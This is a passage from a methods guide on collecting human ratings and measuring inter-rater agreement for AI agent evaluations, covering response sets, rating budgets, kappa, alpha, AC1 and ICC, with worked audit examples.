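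The forced choice shows what the engineers would do if they had to act themselves, while the response sets show how many of them would object if the agent took a given action. An evaluator usually wants to know the latter about a recommendation. For example, waiting was the first choice of three engineers, but eight found it acceptable.

Response sets can be collected by asking raters about each option separately. Survey research has found that people who are instead given a list and told to tick everything that applies tend to tick the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites this finding as its reason for asking separate questions. Its 480 participants saw images of digits and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. For the outage, this means asking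 three short questions, one per action.

Raters must give more answers as the number of options grows. The participants in that study each saw about 70 images and gave about 700 answers. That is feasible when each item is a digit but not when it is a page of logs, so an evaluator with many possible actions will have to shortlist the plausible ones. The shortlist should also let raters propose an unlisted action or say that the information is insufficient. GEB-Bench offered both "no suitable label" and "insufficient evidence", and it let raters accept several labels. Counting every answer that included the intended label raised agreement only from 86.1% to 87.0%, so either most items had one clear answer or raters seldom looked for a second.

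A single "neutral" option is a weaker substitute. In the study of behavioural dispositions, raters could choose it when neither action was clearly preferable, and it counted as half a vote for each. Ten neutral answers therefore gave the same total as five firm votes for each action, even though neutral raters would not mind either action and firm voters would mind one of them. This had little effect on the study, because only 7% of votes were neutral and the main conclusions held without them. It could matter a great deal for an agent that often faces two equally good actions.

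Pairwise comparison is easy for raters and suits a contest between two agents. Scale AI turns many such comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*). Under this model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. Real preferences can violate this rule. Xu, Ruis and colleagues, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such violations in judge models' preferences, which make rankings depend on the baseline model that every other model is compared with.

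A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose one engineer ranks the actions R, W, S from best to worst, a second ranks them W, S, R and a third ranks them S, R, W. Two of the three then prefer R to W, two prefer W to S, and two prefer S to R. Pairwise comparison also cannot show that both options are bad, because raters can only choose one or call a tie.

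Unlike a response set, a graded scale can separate a barely acceptable action from an excellent one. But raters use scales differently. The mental health expert who gave 92% of responses a 2 is one example. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 328 people rated how likely one event was to follow from another on a slider from 0 to 100. To help them use the scale more consistently, the researchers displayed a guide to what its parts meant and gave feedback on five practice examples. Such feedback is riskier with recommendations, because if it treats one debatable action as correct, raters will learn the evaluator's opinion along with the scale.

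For most agent evaluations, the best compromise is probably to ask raters a yes-or-no question about each plausible action and then ask which one they would choose. The second step adds only one question, and together the answers give both columns of the outage table.

### Why a forced choice cannot be undone

Guerdan and colleagues describe mathematically what information forced choice loses. They wrote about raters who judge language model output, but their analysis applies to any list of options.

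The starting point is the response-set distribution θ, the share of raters who hold each possible response set. In the outage example, θ is 0.2 for {R}, 0.3 for {W}, 0.3 for {R, W}, 0.2 for {S, W} and zero for the other three possible sets.

The next part, a matrix F, describes how raters choose one answer from a response set. Each column gives the probabilities that a rater with a particular response set will choose each option. A rater who accepts only R must choose R. Among the ten engineers, all who accept R and W choose R, and all who accept S and W choose S.

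| | {R} | {W} | {R, W} | {S, W} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (θ) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of choosing R | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of choosing W | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of choosing S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each probability in a row by the share above it and adding the products gives the forced-choice distribution, O. For R, that is 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for W and 0.2 for S, which is the 5–3–2 split. In matrix form, O = Fθ. Guerdan and colleagues' fuller version, O = F(Eθ), adds a second matrix, E, to account for mistakes, such as overlooking an option that the rater would accept on a careful reading.

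Forced choices give an evaluator O, but the evaluator wants θ. Three options allow seven possible response sets, and the evaluator observes only three shares. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many response-set distributions fit the same forced choices unless the task is "fully specified", meaning that every response set has its own answer. A panel in which five engineers accept only R, three only W and two only S would also split 5–3–2. So would a panel in which all ten accept everything. Three engineers find waiting reasonable in the first panel and ten do in the second, but the evaluator cannot tell from the votes which panel they have. Adding raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of O more precise.

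The remedy is to tell raters what to do when more than one answer is reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can add "Maybe" and define it as "both 'Yes' and 'No' are reasonable." Each of the three possible response sets then has its own answer, so a rater's answer shows exactly which responses they consider reasonable. With three actions, the same approach would need seven answers, so asking about each action separately is easier.

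A tie-breaking rule recovers only part of the information. Suppose the instructions read, "If waiting is among the actions you would accept, choose it." The same ten engineers would then split W 8, R 2, S 0. The evaluator would know how many accept waiting but would no longer see that five accept a rollback. Without such a rule, each rater breaks ties in their own way. Guerdan and colleagues assume in their model that all raters with the same response set have the same probabilities of choosing each option. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, and it probably would not for engineers whose companies treat downtime differently.

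### What the loss does to later decisions

Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences by using human ratings to choose a judge model. The usual method picks the model whose answers best match people's forced choices, but this can go wrong when people and models choose differently between answers they both accept. For example, a person and a model may both accept "toxic" and "not toxic" as reasonable labels for a comment, yet give opposite answers when they must choose one. Another model may match the person's answer while differing on which labels are reasonable.

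The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tests nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, which concern properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. It assesses how well each model decides which outputs to block and how well it estimates how common a property is among the outputs. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by agreement on response sets.

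The size of the problem varied by task. In the main example in their code notes, Guerdan and colleagues show that the standard method ranked the best judge, GPT o3-Mini, only fourth. In a preprint with eight models, the standard method ranked the best judge on a toxicity task, Mistral Small, second worst. On some other tasks, both methods chose the same model.

The preprint also shows that models differ in how they break ties, as measured by β, the probability that a rater who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When models judged whether summaries were fluent, their estimated β ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53. On that task, choosing a judge by one of the forced-choice measures added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The error increased even under the assumption that the human raters never had ties to break, because the models still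 had them.

The human response sets in these experiments were hypothetical because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values of β for the human raters, based on what they had measured in the models. The experiments therefore show how much forced choice could mislead if people's β lies in that range, but nobody has measured whether it does for these tasks. The best forced-choice measure did almost as well as the response-set measure until the human β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

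An evaluator can estimate β for their own raters from a fairly small sample. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 pairs of ratings, each made up of a forced choice and a response set for the same item, were enough to estimate F and choose a judge nearly as good as one chosen with complete response sets. A company that already has thousands of forced-choice ratings of its agent's rollbacks could therefore ask its engineers for response sets on a small sample of them instead of starting again. The estimate would be less reliable if engineers broke ties differently for different kinds of outage.

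According to Guerdan and colleagues, response sets may also take longer to collect when a question has many options, because raters have to deliberate more, but may save effort on a yes-or-no question, because raters no longer have to break a tie. The researchers say that this needs more study.

### More situations or more raters

A budget for ratings can go towards more items or more raters per item. *N* items with *K* raters each require *N* × *K* ratings. A thousand ratings could cover 500 outages with two engineers rating each, or 50 outages with 20. If one rating takes 15 minutes, both plans use 250 hours of engineers' time.

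For an overall average, such as the share of engineers who would accept the agent's recommendation in a typical outage, it is better to add outages than to add engineers per outage. Outages differ in how acceptable the agent's recommendation is, with variance *b*, and engineers differ over any one outage, with average variance *w*. If *K* engineers rate each of *N* outages and each rating is independent, the variance of the overall average is *b*/*N* + *w*/(*NK*). The budget fixes the total number of ratings, *NK*, and therefore the second term, so only increasing *N* reduces the variance. Suppose *b* is 0.05, *w* is 0.15 and the budget is 1,000 ratings. With 500 outages and two engineers each, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. With 50 outages and 20 engineers each, it is about 3.4.

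For a single outage, however, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate. If half of all engineers would accept a rollback, the share who accept it has a standard error of 35 percentage points in a panel of two and 11 in a panel of 20. Small panels can also get the majority wrong. If engineers favour a rollback by 60% to 40%, a panel of three chosen at random will have a majority against it 35% of the time.

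Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They asked how many ratings an evaluator needs to detect reliably that one model is better than another. They based the simulated raters on five sets of real ratings, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and two questions about job-related tweets.

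For each item, the simulator generated a probability for each possible answer. The human raters and model A both answered according to these probabilities, so A imitated the raters perfectly. The researchers deliberately made model B worse by mixing noise into the probabilities, for example 30% noise. They then scored both models against the simulated raters and checked whether the gap was larger than would be likely if the models were equally good. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each combination of total number of ratings (100 to 50,000) and raters per item (1 to 500).

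The best split depended mostly on the scoring method. One method, accuracy, counts how often a model's most common answer matches the raters'. Another, total variation, measures the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the raters'. The table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference at the 5% significance level with 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

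| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, change of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible answers, several about equally popular, so it took many raters to establish which was the most common. More raters usually made accuracy a worse test, because the majority vote removed model B's noise and there were fewer items to compare the models on. In one set of simulations with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 23% of the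 time with 250 raters for each of ten items, presumably because the two models often tied.

For total variation, the clearest results came with dozens or hundreds of raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google account of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They say evaluators who want to capture the range of opinion often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the split between items and raters per item suits the scoring method.

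The large panels in the table would cover too few items to test an agent. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and the last row covers a single tweet. That can work in a simulation where every item comes from the same simple distribution, but real outages vary much more, and eight of them would miss most of the ways an agent can fail. The panel size also depends on what the evaluator wants to report. For total variation, the confidence intervals around the gap between the models were narrowest with five to eight raters per item on four of the five datasets.

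The simulator also draws every rating independently. A company with ten engineers would use the same people for every item, and someone who always prefers to wait would skew all the results in the same direction. The company could cancel that out by adding engineers, but not by adding outages. Pandita and colleagues did not check their recommendations against newly collected ratings, because that would have required several large datasets. Their figures are better evidence about which way to shift a budget than about exactly how many raters to hire.

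An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents more often matches the majority, or who is looking for rare but serious mistakes, should therefore spend most of the budget on more situations. One who wants to know how opinion divides over particular recommendations should spend it on more raters. Many evaluations need some of both. For example, three engineers could rate every outage, with seven more added when the first three disagree. But this misses some disputes. If opinion is split 70% to 30%, the first three engineers will agree 37% of the time, and the outage will look settled. To estimate how often this happens, the evaluator can have all ten engineers rate a random sample of the outages on which the first three agreed.

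## Measuring how far raters agree

Agreement coefficients are standard formulas for measuring how far raters agree, but they can give very different results for the same ratings. In a recent audit of an agent benchmark, two reviewers gave the same answer 95.5% of the time. Their agreement is 0.17 on one common coefficient and 0.95 on another, where the maximum for both is 1. Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes.

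### An audit of 200 agent calls

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether agents know when to act on their own and when to check with the user first. In one part, models carried out short tasks with simulated tools, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting. A program compared each tool call with the intended one and rejected it if any detail differed, even in format. To find out how often the program was wrong, two reviewers from Pochampally's lab independently judged 200 calls, half of which the program had accepted, without knowing which model had made each call or what the program had decided. They mainly judged whether the call did materially the same thing as the intended action. They also judged whether it was correct, and the table shows the answers to this second question.

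| | Reviewer 2: correct | Reviewer 2: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: correct | 191 | 6 | 197 |
| Reviewer 1: uncertain | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 192 | 8 | 200 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the raters match. Here it is 191/200, or 95.5%. It is easy to understand and always worth reporting, but two reviewers who marked nearly every call correct without reading it would match almost as often.

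### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance matches:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the raw agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of each answer but assigned them to items at random. Reviewer 1 answered "correct" on 98.5% of the calls and Reviewer 2 on 96%, so both would say "correct" by chance on 0.985 × 0.96 = 0.9456 of them. No other answer adds to this, because Reviewer 1 never chose "incorrect" and Reviewer 2 never chose "uncertain". Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.9456) / (1 − 0.9456) = 0.173. Random assignment would have produced about 189 matches, and the reviewers had 191.

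Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. It is undefined when both raters give one identical answer for every item, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happened with the 100 calls that the program had accepted, because both reviewers judged all of them equivalent to the intended action.

Cohen's kappa is meant for cases where the same two raters judge every item, choosing between options with no natural order. Oddly, it can be higher when the raters' standards differ more. Suppose two engineers agree on 70 of 100 recommendations, and one of them accepts 70. Kappa is 0.21 if the other accepts 80, but 0.40 if the other accepts only 50, because fewer matches are then expected by chance.

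### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For each item *i*, it uses the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer:

*P<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *n<sub>ij</sub>*(*n<sub>ij</sub>* − 1) / (*m*(*m* − 1))

There are *m* raters, *n<sub>ij</sub>* of them chose option *j* for item *i*, and the sum runs over the options. The ten engineers in the outage example split 5–3–2 when they had to choose one action, so *P<sub>i</sub>* is (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 0.31. The evaluator averages *P<sub>i</sub>* over all items to get *p<sub>o</sub>*. The chance term *p<sub>e</sub>* is the sum of the squares of each option's share of all ratings, and the rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's. Every item needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different items.

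Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>* / *D<sub>e</sub>*

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn from the whole pool. For unordered options, a match counts as 0 and a mismatch as 1. In the audit, the pool has 389 "correct", 8 "incorrect" and 3 "uncertain" ratings. Two ratings drawn at random differ 5.4% of the time, and the reviewers differed on 4.5% of the calls, so alpha is 0.165. Fleiss' kappa is almost the same, at 0.163, and alpha and kappa converge as the number of ratings grows.

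Alpha's main advantage is that it allows missing ratings and a varying number of raters, so it works when three engineers rate every outage and seven more join if the first three disagree. But the extra ratings would give disputed outages more weight, which would tend to lower alpha. A fairer figure would use only the first three ratings of each outage.

The evaluator can also choose how to measure the distance between two answers. For response sets, one reasonable distance is the number of options that only one rater accepts, divided by the number that at least one rater accepts. If one engineer accepts only a rollback and another accepts either a rollback or waiting, their answers are 0.5 apart instead of counting simply as a disagreement.

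Pochampally used alpha to measure agreement on the benchmark's main labels. For each of 156 scenarios, three computer science students chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Alpha was 0.437 for the four options and 0.543 when the last three were combined. The students agreed more about whether the agent should act than about what it should do instead.

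### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for ratings in which one answer is much more common than the rest. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

*p<sub>e</sub>* = (1 / (*K* − 1)) Σ π<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>)

*K* is the number of options and π<sub>k</sub> is option *k*'s share of all the ratings. In the audit, the shares are 0.9725, 0.02 and 0.0075, which gives a chance term of 0.027 and an AC1 of (0.955 − 0.027) / (1 − 0.027) = 0.954. AC1 works for two or more raters, and a version called AC2 counts nearby ratings on an ordered scale as partial agreement.

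With two options, AC1's chance term is the rate at which two ratings drawn at random would differ, while the chance term in Fleiss' kappa is the rate at which they would match. Both terms are 0.5 when the ratings are evenly split. As one answer becomes more common, the term in Fleiss' kappa rises towards 1 and the term in AC1 falls towards 0. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) points out that AC1's term cannot exceed 0.5. AC1 in effect treats lopsided ratings as a sign that most items were easy and needed little guessing, whereas Cohen's kappa treats them as a sign that the raters would often match even without looking at the items.

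### When one answer dominates

An artificial example shows how strongly the mix of items affects the coefficients. Suppose two engineers judge whether an agent's recommendations are acceptable, each recommendation has a right answer, and each engineer independently finds it 85% of the time. They are both right on 72.25% of items and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5% whatever the mix of acceptable and unacceptable recommendations.

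| Share of recommendations that are acceptable | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 74.5% | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 74.5% | 0.15 | 0.63 |

The engineers are equally accurate in every row, yet kappa falls and AC1 rises. Statisticians call low kappa at high raw agreement the "kappa paradox". Zec and colleagues recommend always using AC1 to avoid it, but AC1 also changes with the mix of items. Ratings of a good agent are likely to be lopsided, since most of its recommendations will be acceptable. Either statistic may therefore differ between a weak agent and a strong one even when the raters are equally accurate on both.

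A low kappa can still reflect a real problem. The two reviewers in the audit disagreed on the correctness of nine calls and the equivalence of six. AC1 is similar for both judgments, at 0.954 and 0.968, but kappa is 0.173 for correctness and 0.687 for equivalence. The reviewers agreed that six calls were not equivalent to the intended action, but they never marked the same call incorrect. They applied "correct" differently to calls that took a different action, such as a safer substitute, and Pochampally decided not to rely on the correctness label.

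Which coefficient matters more depends on how the evaluator will use the ratings. The audit's ratings are good enough to estimate the share of correct calls, which one reviewer puts at 98.5% and the other at 96%. But they are nearly useless for finding the incorrect calls, because the two reviewers never marked the same call as incorrect, and AC1 would not have revealed this.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, shows the same pattern. In it, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. They first judged whether each criticism was correct. If they thought it was, they rated its significance, and if they also thought it at least marginally significant, they judged whether enough evidence supported it. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists independently judged correctness.

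| Judgment | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, human reviews | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Correctness, AI reviews | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Evidence, all reviews | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Significance (three levels), all reviews | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because most answers fell into one category. This choice makes sense for evidence and significance. Measured by kappa, the scientists agreed more on significance, although they gave different answers 40% of the time.

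On correctness, however, AC1 obscures a difference between human and AI reviews. Based on rough calculations from the published figures, both scientists marked a criticism incorrect about 11 times in 568 for human reviews, and they split on 87 criticisms. For AI reviews, both marked a criticism incorrect about 25 times in 340, with 42 splits. When one scientist thought a human reviewer's criticism was wrong, the other agreed about one time in five. For AI reviewers' criticisms, the other agreed slightly more than half the time. An evaluator can directly report the share of items marked wrong by one rater that the other also marked wrong, which is easier to interpret than either coefficient.

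### Ordered answers and numerical scores

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5, but the ordinary kappas count both pairs simply as mismatches. Weighted kappa allows for the distance:

κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>o<sub>ij</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>ij</sub>e<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *o<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of items that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, *e<sub>ij</sub>* is the share expected by chance, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the penalty for that pair of scores. The penalty can be the distance between the scores (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Squaring makes near misses count for relatively little. Alpha and AC2 can use similar distances.

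The choice of coefficient can make mediocre agreement look good. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of legal search results, on a scale from 1 to 4, with those of several judge models. GPT-4o gave the same score as people 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.35, alpha was 0.70, and AC2 was 0.63 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights. Most mismatches were presumably between neighbouring scores, which weighted coefficients penalise less. If the evaluator plans to block every result that scores below 3, a difference between 2 and 3 matters as much as any other, and a weighted coefficient will make the ratings look more dependable than they are.

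Correlation is a poor substitute for agreement, because it measures only whether raters' scores rise and fall together. In the same study, LLaMA2-70B matched the human score less often than Prometheus2-8x7B did (26% of the time against 40%), but its scores had a higher rank correlation with the human scores (0.68 against 0.53).

For numerical scores, such as a rating from 0 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

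ICC = *b* / (*b* + *w*)

As in the earlier discussion of budgets, *b* is the variance between items and *w* is the variance between ratings of the same item. Averaging *k* ratings reduces *w* to *w*/*k*, so the share of variance that lies between items becomes *b*/(*b* + *w*/*k*). In the film study, this share was 0.30 for a single rating of satisfaction. The formula predicts 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5) = 0.68 for an average of five, close to the 0.69 the researchers reported.

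*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, lists three versions of the ICC, each for single or averaged ratings. The formula above suits a study in which different people rate each item. If the same people rate every item, the evaluator must decide whether a rater who is always stricter counts as disagreeing. Suppose one engineer scores four recommendations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The "consistency" version of the ICC ignores the constant gap and gives 1, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it and gives 0.77. Consistency is enough for ranking agents that the same engineers have rated. Absolute agreement is the better choice if a fixed cutoff decides what happens, for example if any recommendation scored below 3 goes to a human.

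The ICC has its own form of the skew problem. If an agent's recommendations are all about equally good, *b* is close to zero and the ICC will be low even if the raters never differ by more than a point.

### Choosing a coefficient

The design of the study settles most of the choice.

| Ratings | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same two raters throughout, unordered options | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more ratings per item, always the same number, unordered options | Fleiss' kappa |
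| Missing ratings or a varying number per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Ordered options | Weighted kappa for two raters; alpha or AC2 for any number |
| Numerical scores | ICC |
| One answer dominates | AC1 and kappa or alpha together, with the counts |

The evaluator should choose a coefficient before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the highest figure. Publishing the table of counts lets readers calculate any other coefficient.

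Every coefficient also needs a confidence interval, since it comes from a sample of items. The usual method is to resample the rated items many times, recalculate the coefficient each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results. For the equivalence labels in the audit, the interval around a kappa of 0.687 is wide even with 200 calls, running from 0.451 to 0.868. This interval reflects only the choice of calls, so two different reviewers might have produced a value outside it.

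### How the labels changed a model ranking

The audit also shows that small disagreements can affect an evaluation's conclusions. Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions and then carry out the same tasks with tools. One analysis ranked the models by how often they said the agent should act, and again by how often their own tool calls matched the intended action. Under the program's strict rule, the two rankings were close to opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.758. Only 20% of the pairs of models came in the same order in both.

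Much of that pattern came from the program's strictness. Of the 100 rejected calls in the audit, one reviewer judged 88 equivalent to the intended action and the other judged 92. When Pochampally corrected the models' scores with the first reviewer's labels, the correlation shrank to −0.212, and 44.4% of pairs kept their order. With the second reviewer's labels, the correlation was −0.394, and 37.8% of pairs kept their order. Averaging the two corrected scores gave a correlation of −0.236, with an interval from −0.517 to 0.043, so there may be no relationship. Each model had only 14 to 18 audited calls of this kind, and Pochampally considers the corrected scores too imprecise to rank the models.

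The two reviewers agreed on 97% of the calls, yet one correlation was almost twice the other. No agreement coefficient would have predicted this difference. A simple precaution is to repeat the final analysis with each rater's labels separately and check whether the conclusion holds.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Many papers describe agreement using labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries and, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, acknowledged that they were arbitrary.

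The labels also depend on how common each answer is and how many options the raters have. The two engineers who were right 85% of the time would have "moderate" agreement on an evenly split set and "slight" agreement on a set where 95% of the recommendations were acceptable. If they instead chose between ten equally common options and spread their mistakes evenly, their kappa would be 0.69, or "substantial" agreement.

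*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) warns against using labels such as "slight" and "almost perfect" for AC1, because its values are not comparable with those of kappa. Kim and colleagues still apply the labels to AC1. Their raters' agreement on whether human reviewers' criticisms were correct is "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1, although both are calculated from the same ratings.

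Krippendorff's own guidance is stricter. Under it, an alpha of at least 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Krippendorff also advises setting the minimum according to how serious a wrong conclusion would be. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) adapts this guidance to agents and proposes at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for ratings of safety or bias, and 0.80 for ratings that decide whether a system is deployed. These figures are also conventions, and they are most useful for questions that should have one answer, such as whether an agent had permission to act. If several actions are reasonable, a minimum of 0.80 could push an evaluator to drop the disputed situations or to train raters until they all give the same answer.

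### What published evaluations report

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and language models, published between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 26 reported no agreement coefficient and another five gave only raw percentages, so 31 lacked a chance-corrected statistic, although Caban puts that number at 26. Another 11 used a coefficient that Caban considers wrong for the design, such as an unweighted kappa for an ordered scale.

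The survey cannot show how common these gaps are in the field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of problem and some categories contained only papers expected to have them. Five of the 55 papers involved no ratings at all. Others, including τ-bench, score agents with a fixed program, so there is no second rater to compare. In both cases a missing kappa is not an oversight, although someone still needs to check that the program's scores are correct.

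Caban's count of papers with no coefficient is much more reliable than Caban's judgement that 80% of the papers used coefficients incorrectly, incompletely or not at all. Caban coded all 55 papers, and the only other coders were three language models. The four agreed well on which coefficient a paper reported (an alpha of 0.834) but much less on whether that coefficient suited the study's design (0.536, below Caban's own minimum for exploratory work). Their estimates of the share of papers with such problems ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Between 8 and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence did not appear in the papers.

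### Why low agreement can be useful and high agreement can be wrong

Low agreement may come from the answer format. When each of the ten engineers had to choose one action, only 14 of the 45 pairs of engineers (31%) chose the same one. But 35 of the 45 pairs (78%) had at least one action that both engineers accepted. A coefficient based on the forced choices would make the panel look deeply divided, even though most pairs could have agreed on an action.

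Averaging can also make noisy ratings useful. If a single rating has an ICC of 0.30, the average of ten ratings has an ICC of 0.81. This works when raters share a view and their ratings vary randomly around it. If they hold opposing views, the average will be stable but may not match any rater's opinion.

The mental health experts described earlier are an example of this second kind. Caban cites their ICCs of 0.087 to 0.295 and an alpha of −0.203, and concludes that the quality they were rating needs a better definition. That may be part of the explanation, but the clearly negative alpha also suggests that the experts applied opposing standards, as their written comments indicated. Careless marking would tend to produce an alpha near zero. Each expert's ratings may accurately record a defensible position, even though the three sets do not match.

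High agreement shows only that raters gave the same answers. They may share a blind spot, as the two raters in the Kubernetes study did. Zec and colleagues describe three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials by design and put most in the most common category, partly because they lacked the expertise to recognise the rarer designs. Raters who can't recognise an unusual fault will all mark the recommendation as fine, and both raw agreement and AC1 will be high.

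Agreement can also rise because raters have settled on a convention, as Im's two labellers did for policy compliance. Higher agreement then shows only that they are applying the same rule, which could be a bad one.

A fixed rule is the extreme case of consistency, because it always gives the same result for the same answer. Caban's example is a program that checks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for the word "Paris". It will wrongly pass "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

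Agreement with human raters can be misleading for the same reason. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that searched each scenario for certain words and phrases, such as those suggesting risk. The rule matched the students' majority label in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether the agent could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 cases.

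## Finding out why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient doesn't show why raters disagree. If five engineers choose a rollback and three choose to wait, some may have misread the log, some may be guessing at a missing fact, and some may care more about preserving evidence than about downtime. The evaluator should correct the misreadings, supply the missing fact and respect the difference in priorities. To find out which of these reasons applies to each rater, the evaluator has to ask them.

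### Five checks

The checks below deal with the correctable causes one at a time. A difference that survives all of them is probably legitimate disagreement.

| Check | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters some items again | Raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | Inconsistency could explain the split |
| | Raters repeat their answers | The difference is lasting, though it may be a lasting mistake |
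| Ask for reasons | A reason contradicts the records | Mistake |
| | Raters assume different facts | Missing information |
| | Raters accept the same facts but weigh them differently | Differing priorities |
| Supply the missing fact and ask again | Answers converge | Missing information caused the split |
| Clarify the instructions and ask again | Answers converge | Raters had understood the question differently |
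| Show raters each other's reasons | Each finds the other's reason acceptable | Several answers are defensible |
| | Each rejects the other's reason | Conflicting priorities, or a mistake that somebody else must find |

Having raters judge some items twice shows how much disagreement to expect from inconsistency alone. Suppose each engineer has a settled view on whether a rollback is acceptable in each outage, but departs from it 10% of the time through haste or fatigue. An engineer who judges the same outage twice will then give two different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Two engineers who share a settled view will also differ 18% of the time. If pairs of engineers actually differ on 40% of outages, they must hold opposite settled views on about a third of outages.

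Experts can answer the same question differently at different times. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that asked surgeons about 19 test cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the answers changed. Repeating items to check a rater's consistency works best weeks later and without warning, because a rater who remembers an item may repeat the old answer. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example when an engineer misreads the same log line both times.

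When the reasons point to a missing fact, such as whether the release changed the database format, the evaluator can supply it and ask the raters again. Some raters should answer again without the new fact, since people also change their answers for no particular reason. If both groups change their answers equally often, the fact made no difference.

New instructions should clarify the question without settling the dispute. "Judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time" removes a misunderstanding. "Prefer whatever restores the service fastest" would also get the engineers to agree, but only by imposing one side's priorities.

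For the final check, raters should see the reasons without names and say whether a competent engineer could act on them, even if the raters themselves disagree. An engineer who would still roll back may accept that waiting is reasonable for a company that has to account for every payment. Running the checks on a few items where everyone agreed is also useful, because a mistake that all the raters share produces no disagreement.

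### Separating mistakes from defensible answers

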